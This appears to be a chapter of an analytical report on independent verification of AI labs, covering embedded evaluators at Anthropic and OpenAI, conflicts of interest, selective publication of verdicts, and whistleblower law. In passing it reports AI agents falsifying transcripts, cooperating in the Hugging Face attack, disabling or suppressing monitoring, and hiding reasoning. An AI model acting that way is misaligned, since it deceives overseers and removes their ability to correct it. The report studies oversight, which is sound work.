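The three visits support the investigators' view that the access was valuable. After the first visit, they could not draw confident conclusions. By the end, they could show that their records were nearly complete, and they could correct OpenAI's explanation of the motive. But this improvement depended on OpenAI being willing to invite them back. They learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the transcripts. If OpenAI had settled for the second draft, with its warning about missing records, METR would have published without knowing about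 the falsification.

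## Who chooses the questions, the evaluators and what is published

OpenAI decided which questions METR and Redwood would answer about the Hugging Face attack, which records they received and what to cut from their report. When a lab is checked by an outside verifier, it may choose the risks and thresholds, choose the verifier, pay for the work, grant access and edit the report. Each of these powers can leave readers with a false impression, even when the verifier is honest and every published sentence is true.

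### How a true report can mislead

A lab's model might disable its monitoring software in 4 per cent of runs. If the lab asks a verifier only whether the model could help beginners make a virus, the verifier may truthfully answer no, and a newspaper may report that outside experts found the model safe. If the lab asks about monitoring but sets the danger threshold at 5 per cent, the verifier will truthfully report that the model is below it.

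The lab could also pick a verifier whose standard test has ten runs. If the behaviour occurs in 4 per cent of runs, that test has a 66 per cent chance of missing it. Payment affects what verifiers write more slowly. A firm that hopes for another contract may write of "isolated cases" instead of giving the rate, and both descriptions are accurate. If the lab controls access, it can supply a checkpoint from before the behaviour developed. If it can edit the report, it can remove the 4 per cent figure as confidential and leave a sentence saying that the model occasionally interfered with monitoring.

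The choice of question matters even when nobody wants to mislead. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that laboratory results may not hold in real use. They cite a METR trial in which programmers unexpectedly took longer to finish their work with AI tools. "Can the model write this program?" and "Does the model make programmers faster?" can therefore have different true answers. A lab could ask the first question to look powerful or the second to look harmless.

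Giving up one power achieves little if the lab keeps the others. A lab gives up nothing by promising not to edit the report if the verifier never sees the important records. But a lab may also have a power and barely use it. METR disclosed that its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The post still said that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. OpenAI evidently approved an unflattering result, but readers can't know whether METR left anything out because it expected OpenAI to object.

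### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI soon added that assessors should have "editorial independence". These pledges covered access and editing, but the companies still chose the evaluators.

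Six days later, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked for more. The forum is an industry group of evaluators, and more than 200 researchers eventually signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Under its conditions, a lab should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The lab should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, talk to employees one-to-one and report directly to the board. They should also be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome.

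Under the letter's proposal, labs could still redact reports, within a time limit, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. The exception for intellectual property is wide. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs consider most valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio or Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, so they have an interest in more work and better terms for evaluators. Yet the letter says that embedded evaluation should complement greater public transparency, not replace it. This is more persuasive coming from people who would gain if governments and the public relied on evaluators alone.

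On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord's promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct these assessments. Under that wording, a company could comply by choosing a single firm and a single question for it to answer.

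### Apollo's proposal to test stated claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by a developer. Apollo was concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

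1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model's reasoning became subversive, someone would detect it.

This design makes a lab commit to claims that evidence can contradict. One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming that claim would require checking all of the model's work inside the company. The claims also cover far more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

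Testing stated claims misses any danger that nobody has made a claim about. A lab that writes its own claims can also make them easy to satisfy. Apollo avoided this by writing the four claims itself, and the list OpenAI adopted in November is almost the same. Apollo, as the verifier, therefore had a large say in choosing the questions, although OpenAI limited the models and periods they would cover.

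### The negotiations in October

The pledges were harder to put into a contract. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish and feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets, but with so few qualified evaluators it would also make each team more dependent on a single company and less able to compare companies.

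By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators, according to one source. Anthropic told Reuters that the description of its demands did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not ask to approve the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information.

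On 14 October METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

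Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team can't see customer data or legally privileged communications. It normally can't see model architecture either, because METR works with other companies, but Anthropic says it will try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

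Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction is excessive without revealing what it covers. These terms restrict Anthropic more than the agreement behind METR's heavily redacted assessment of AI-driven acceleration. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that project was separate from the embedded team. Its redactions are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the new terms.

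Anthropic's newer partners have weaker rights than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Accenture's partnership is also at an early stage, and its access and publication rights are more limited than METR's.

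These terms come close to what Amodei promised for METR, but not for first-tier partners, because Anthropic's power to approve their reports gives it editorial control. Anthropic wants to learn whether a new partner can keep secrets and has the necessary skill. That is a good reason to limit what the partner sees at first and to remove secrets from its report, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be able to block a report that contains no secrets.

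Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks to spot serious risks early, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator chooses the examiners and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily.

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing the four claims about subversion and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and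 debug training.

The four will have very different roles. Within the selected run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers is more like help with OpenAI's own testing than a separate check.

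Apollo will receive code, training data and results from training runs, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, which can cover the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. An outsider could hardly tell whether OpenAI had followed the rule, since an embarrassing training record may also contain real trade secrets. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is a more useful protection.

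Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week in August, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and report any it found. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers what the engineer had said.

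The rule is reasonable in some ways, since employees misremember, pass on rumours and talk about projects they barely know, and a published mistake could be unfair to the company. But in other fields an investigator can publish what an employee says as testimony, with a warning about how reliable it is. The rule does the most harm when something went wrong and nobody recorded it, because a conversation may then be the only evidence.

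Apollo can also speak only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which will discourage any employee who wants to criticise the company in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio carried NPR's report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

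OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge.

The table compares the strongest arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

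| | Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Models, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Equal to senior staff doing comparable work | Roughly equal to internal risk assessors, usually without model architecture | Material relevant to the four claims |
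| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with limits on publishing what they say |
| Redaction | Time-limited and only for listed interests | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| Right to object | Open about access, methods and terms | METR may call redactions excessive | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations |

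Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly closer to the minimum on access and conversations. OpenAI does better on the Forum's request for several organisations with different expertise, since Anthropic has given full access only to METR. METR now works inside both companies, which makes comparisons possible, but a mistaken assumption at METR could affect what the public believes about both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

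### Who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its other research and engineering. If a company withdrew these, METR could still pay its staff but would find it much harder to study that company's models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

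The Hugging Face report shows how this can affect an honest verifier. METR and Redwood admitted that they worried about discouraging future invitations. They also said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Even if the report kept all the facts, emphasis and tone influence which ones readers remember.

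David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic adds that METR and Anthropic both have links to the AI safety movement. Such ties could make METR too lenient with Anthropic or too ready to find danger, and refusing payment doesn't prevent either. Rules about individuals, such as Apollo Research's ban on anyone evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest, help only a little.

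Accenture's conflict of interest is plainer. On the day the Evaluator Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business Accenture had bought that year, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) centres on this admission.

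Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, including Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The blogger claudenews (2026) argues in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* that experience with customers may make Accenture a better evaluator but also give it more to lose from an inconvenient finding. The partnership appears to break the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab. However, a small nonprofit would struggle to supply as many people, and METR can refuse payment only while donors are willing to cover its costs.

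### Hiring three verifiers and publishing one verdict

A lab can mislead readers by choosing which verdict to publish, even if every verifier is competent and incorruptible. Suppose a verifier calls a safe model safe 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe model safe 20 per cent of the time. A "safe" verdict is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.2, the likelihood ratio). A reader who began with even odds would be 82 per cent confident that the model is safe after seeing that verdict.

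Now suppose the lab quietly hires three such verifiers and publishes the most favourable verdict. It can publish "safe" unless all three say "unsafe". If their errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one favourable verdict is

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent for a safe model, and

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent for an unsafe one.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.999 ÷ 0.488, or about 2. Readers should be only 67 per cent confident, but if they don't know about the other two verifiers, they will still be 82 per cent confident.

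| What the lab does | "Safe" if the model is safe | "Safe" if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires one verifier and publishes its verdict | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Hires three and publishes the best verdict | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Hires ten and publishes the best verdict | nearly 100% | 89.3% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Hires three and publishes all, and all say "safe" | 72.9% | 0.8% | 91 | 99% |

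The same three verifiers can therefore provide very strong or rather weak evidence, depending on whether the lab has to publish all their verdicts. If they all made the same mistakes, hiring more verifiers would make no difference, whether or not the lab had to publish every verdict.

A lab can make this kind of selection impossible by naming each verifier before the work starts and publishing every verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have named their partners, and Apollo has announced that it will publish two reports, so people would notice if either never appeared. The risk is greater in Anthropic's first tier, where a report needs the company's approval. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked one, and SecureBio published its earlier review. But readers could rely more on first-tier reports if Anthropic listed every review it commissioned, including any it refused to approve.

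### What happened when Gujarat changed its pollution audits

Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years to test an alternative on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

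They randomly divided the plants into two groups and left the old arrangement in place for one. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings soon after each visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

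Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Evidently, some owners decided that once reports were more truthful, reducing pollution would cost them less than being caught.

The experiment is good evidence that the way people choose, pay and check auditors can change both what auditors report and what companies do. It can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Nor is it evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR, which takes no payment and publishes criticism of the companies it studies, has little in common with a firm selling cheap certificates. Accenture's position is closer to the auditors', since its client chooses and pays it, but it has a large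 reputation to protect.

Central payment would be the easiest reform to copy. Labs could contribute to a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent board could pay the evaluators. Random assignment is harder because there are only a few leading AI labs and perhaps two or three teams qualified to examine a given risk, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. The board could still exclude any team with a conflict of interest and draw one of the rest by lot, which would stop a lab from choosing the friendliest.

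Re-checks would carry over well wherever there is something definite to check. If a verifier has classified 500 transcripts as harmless or deceptive, a second team could re-read 50 at random. If the verifier had misjudged 10 per cent of the 500, the chance that the sample contained none of its mistakes would be about 0.4 per cent. A judgement that a model's overall risk is "low" is much harder to check, because no instrument can measure the true risk.

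These reforms would change who chooses and pays the verifier, but leave the other three powers with the lab. In Gujarat the state set the pollution limits, and auditors could take readings from the chimneys themselves. The regulator could also penalise a plant for a bad reading, which gave owners a reason to care about what the auditors found. AI companies largely set their own thresholds, and a verifier can't measure anything inside a company until it is given access.

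### Whether labs exaggerate danger or understate it

How much these powers matter depends partly on what a lab wants readers to believe, and critics disagree about that. Some think labs exaggerate the dangers. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hold back smaller companies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar accusation the next month, after Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used Claude. A frightening claim can also advertise a product, since a model too dangerous to release must be powerful.

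In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that warnings about hypothetical future catastrophes draw attention away from the harm AI companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. A lab that chose evaluators only for questions about runaway AI could publish many honest reports without anyone examining these complaints.

In October 2025, Amodei replied to the charge against Anthropic by pointing out that the company had supported an exemption for smaller businesses in California's AI safety law. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't want to use that particular law against start-ups, but it doesn't show that the company's warnings are accurate.

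Other critics think labs understate danger because they have so much to lose. Reuters notes that both companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations while they negotiated with evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied to such criticism that the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

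The labs' actions are consistent with more than one motive. Clubic observed that Anthropic's signing of the accord encourages suspicion that the company invited evaluators under pressure, while Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

Both groups of critics may also be right about different claims, since a lab may want investors to see a powerful model and regulators to see a harmless one. The cases outsiders have examined partly fit this pattern. An OpenAI manager overstated what GPT-5 had achieved on the Erdős problems, while the company's first account of the Hugging Face attack left out how many agents were involved and that they had cooperated. According to Boston 25 News, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was better at attacking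 networks than earlier models, so not every impressive claim is just marketing.

A few well-known cases can't establish a general bias, because outsiders tend to examine claims that already look suspicious. In a fairer test, labs would register their figures in advance and someone else would choose which ones verifiers check. If labs had no consistent bias, the verifier's figure would be lower than the lab's about half the time. The chance of it being lower in 15 or more of 20 independent checks would be only about 2 per cent, so that result would be good evidence that labs exaggerate the danger. If the verifier's figure were higher that often, it would be equally good evidence that they understate it.

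## Employee allegations and the legal power to demand evidence

Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. When an employee alleges a danger and the company denies it, says nothing or refuses access, a verifier has only the employee's account as evidence.

Suppose an engineer tells a verifier that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring on 3 September, and that a manager decided not to record the incident. The verifier can confirm that the engineer works on that team and had access to the logs. It can ask whether the engineer read the log, heard about it from a colleague or guessed from a gap in the data, then ask again a week later to see whether the details change. If these checks support the account, the verifier can report that someone in a position to know made a specific and consistent allegation. But it can't report that the model switched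 off its monitoring, and it knows even less about how often that happens or why.

Specific testimony is still valuable because it helps a later investigator find evidence. If an employee names a date, a training run and a monitoring system, the investigator can look for particular records, whereas a claim such as "the models are out of control" is too vague to check.

Later events can also support a warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats to OpenAI. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The alert that OpenAI failed to act on in June fits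 that warning. If the employees gave the warning in writing, its date would prove that they were not speaking in hindsight. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warning in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

### When several sources agree

Several sources are more convincing than one if each saw the evidence separately. Suppose a reader gives an allegation a 20 per cent chance of being true, and an employee is three times as likely to make the allegation if it is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent source multiplies them by 3.

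| Who makes the allegation | Odds that it is true | Reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 3 to 4 | 43 per cent |
| Two independent employees | 9 to 4 | 69 per cent |
| Three independent employees | 27 to 4 | 87 per cent |
| Three employees repeating what one colleague told them | 3 to 4 | 43 per cent |

By this arithmetic, two dozen independent sources would make almost any allegation certain, so it matters a great deal how the people behind the Axios report learned what they told Mills. Each of them knows their own worries first-hand, so together they are good evidence that many employees are worried. But if most of them learned about concealed reasoning from the same internal document, they are little better than a single source on what the models did.

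An interviewer can look for a shared origin by asking each person how and when they found out, and by asking about details the document does not contain. If three people make the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong date, they probably got it from the same place. Colleagues' accounts also become less independent if they compare memories before talking to an investigator, even if each of them saw the incident.

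Other employees' silence is also evidence, but only if they feel free to speak. If ten people would have seen an incident and each had a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, all ten would stay silent about 0.1 per cent of the time. If fear reduced each person's chance of speaking to 5 per cent, all ten would stay silent about 60 per cent of the time. If staff are afraid, a company therefore cannot reassure anyone by pointing out that nobody else has complained.

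### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says he also helped investigate the attack.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal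 phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. After the three published a letter to its board and safety committees, OpenAI replied on 9 October that its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator,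 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says a manager told him OpenAI had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

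Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

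Although Balesni and Korbak both have an interest in clearing their names, each has first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI told him, but not of its motive. Together, their accounts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave contact with outsiders as a reason. OpenAI partly confirmed this when it told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, although it said this was not the only reason. An employee can do an authorised job through an unauthorised channel, so both sides could be telling the truth about the contacts and still disagree about whether they justified dismissal.

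The chats might have shown whether anyone leaked secrets to Greenblatt, but any messages that have been automatically deleted can no longer be used as evidence for or against the researchers. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An investigator could still examine OpenAI's written policy, the findings of its inquiry, and its treatment of other employees who used Signal for similar work. METR would be the wrong organisation to do this because it was one of the outside parties in question, has since hired Greenblatt, and needs OpenAI's cooperation for other work. It declined to comment on the dismissals.

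OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Thezvi accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish such details, but he thinks the dismissals will discourage people from speaking. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the company has not said publicly what the three did that other employees should avoid. The researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

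The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR was one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Under OpenAI's attestation rule, what employees tell Apollo still has little force on its own.

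In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That makes the researchers' warnings about monitoring somewhat more credible, but it is not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

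### Whom an employee may lawfully tell

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They wanted employees to be able to take concerns anonymously to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The protections since adopted or proposed in the United States cover reports to regulators, and some cover reports inside the company, but they do not name private verifiers.

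California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It prohibits developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report danger, or from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's other rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines that as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also requires the biggest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

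| Protection | What it covers | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, reported by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Security lapses, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, reported by employees or contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or internal investigators |
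| The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme | Breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors about a danger | The commission, with anonymity for people who report through a lawyer |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Confidential disclosure of a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Government officials or a lawyer |

Private verifiers such as METR and Apollo do not appear in the last column. Korbak could talk to METR because OpenAI had assigned him to do so, so OpenAI could also set the limits. SB 53 would not protect an employee who took the same evidence to METR without permission, even if METR were the organisation best able to judge it.

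There are lawful ways around this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53 because it is part of the Commerce Department. An attorney general who receives a report could also hire a private verifier as an expert. The employee would be protected for reporting to the attorney general, and someone competent would still examine the evidence.

SB 53's threshold for protection may exclude many worrying cases. A researcher who sees a model hide its reasoning in a test might find it hard to connect this to a specific danger on the scale the law requires. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not be a covered employee. But SB 53 makes it easier for covered employees to win if they sue, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have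 dismissed them anyway. Balesni says he discussed his concerns about opaque model designs with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations would be more likely to count as protected reports than anything he said to Greenblatt, but a court would still have to decide whether he was describing a specific and substantial danger.

In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. The commission can receive secrets in confidence and investigate them, but its job is to protect investors. It would have little reason to pursue a company over a dangerous model if the company had described the model honestly to investors.

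In the European Union, general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act internally or to the authorities. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports. The law protects public disclosure in narrower cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An employee might therefore be protected for publishing a finding in an emergency but not for showing it to a private verifier beforehand.

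### Who can demand evidence

A letter from a politician often achieves little, because an individual member of Congress can only ask for evidence, while a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs, but neither company released them, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic also did not say how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorised container. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September about reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

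Some authorities already have the power to demand answers, or will soon.

| Authority | What it can obtain | Since when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Documents about general-purpose models, and access to test them, including source code | August 2026 for enforcement | Little by default, because officials must protect trade secrets |
| California, under SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks of using models internally | January 2026 | Companies' published safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions, and a yearly anonymised account of incidents from 2027 |
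| New York, under the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Published frameworks and a yearly report by a new state office |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony about unfair or deceptive business practices | Long-standing | Usually nothing until it publishes a report or brings a case |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, by subpoena under general state laws | Long-standing | Court filings, if they sue |

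The EU has the most direct power to test a model. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, so a private verifier could have access that the company isn't free to withdraw. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point, so it is doubtful that the Act covers an experimental model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

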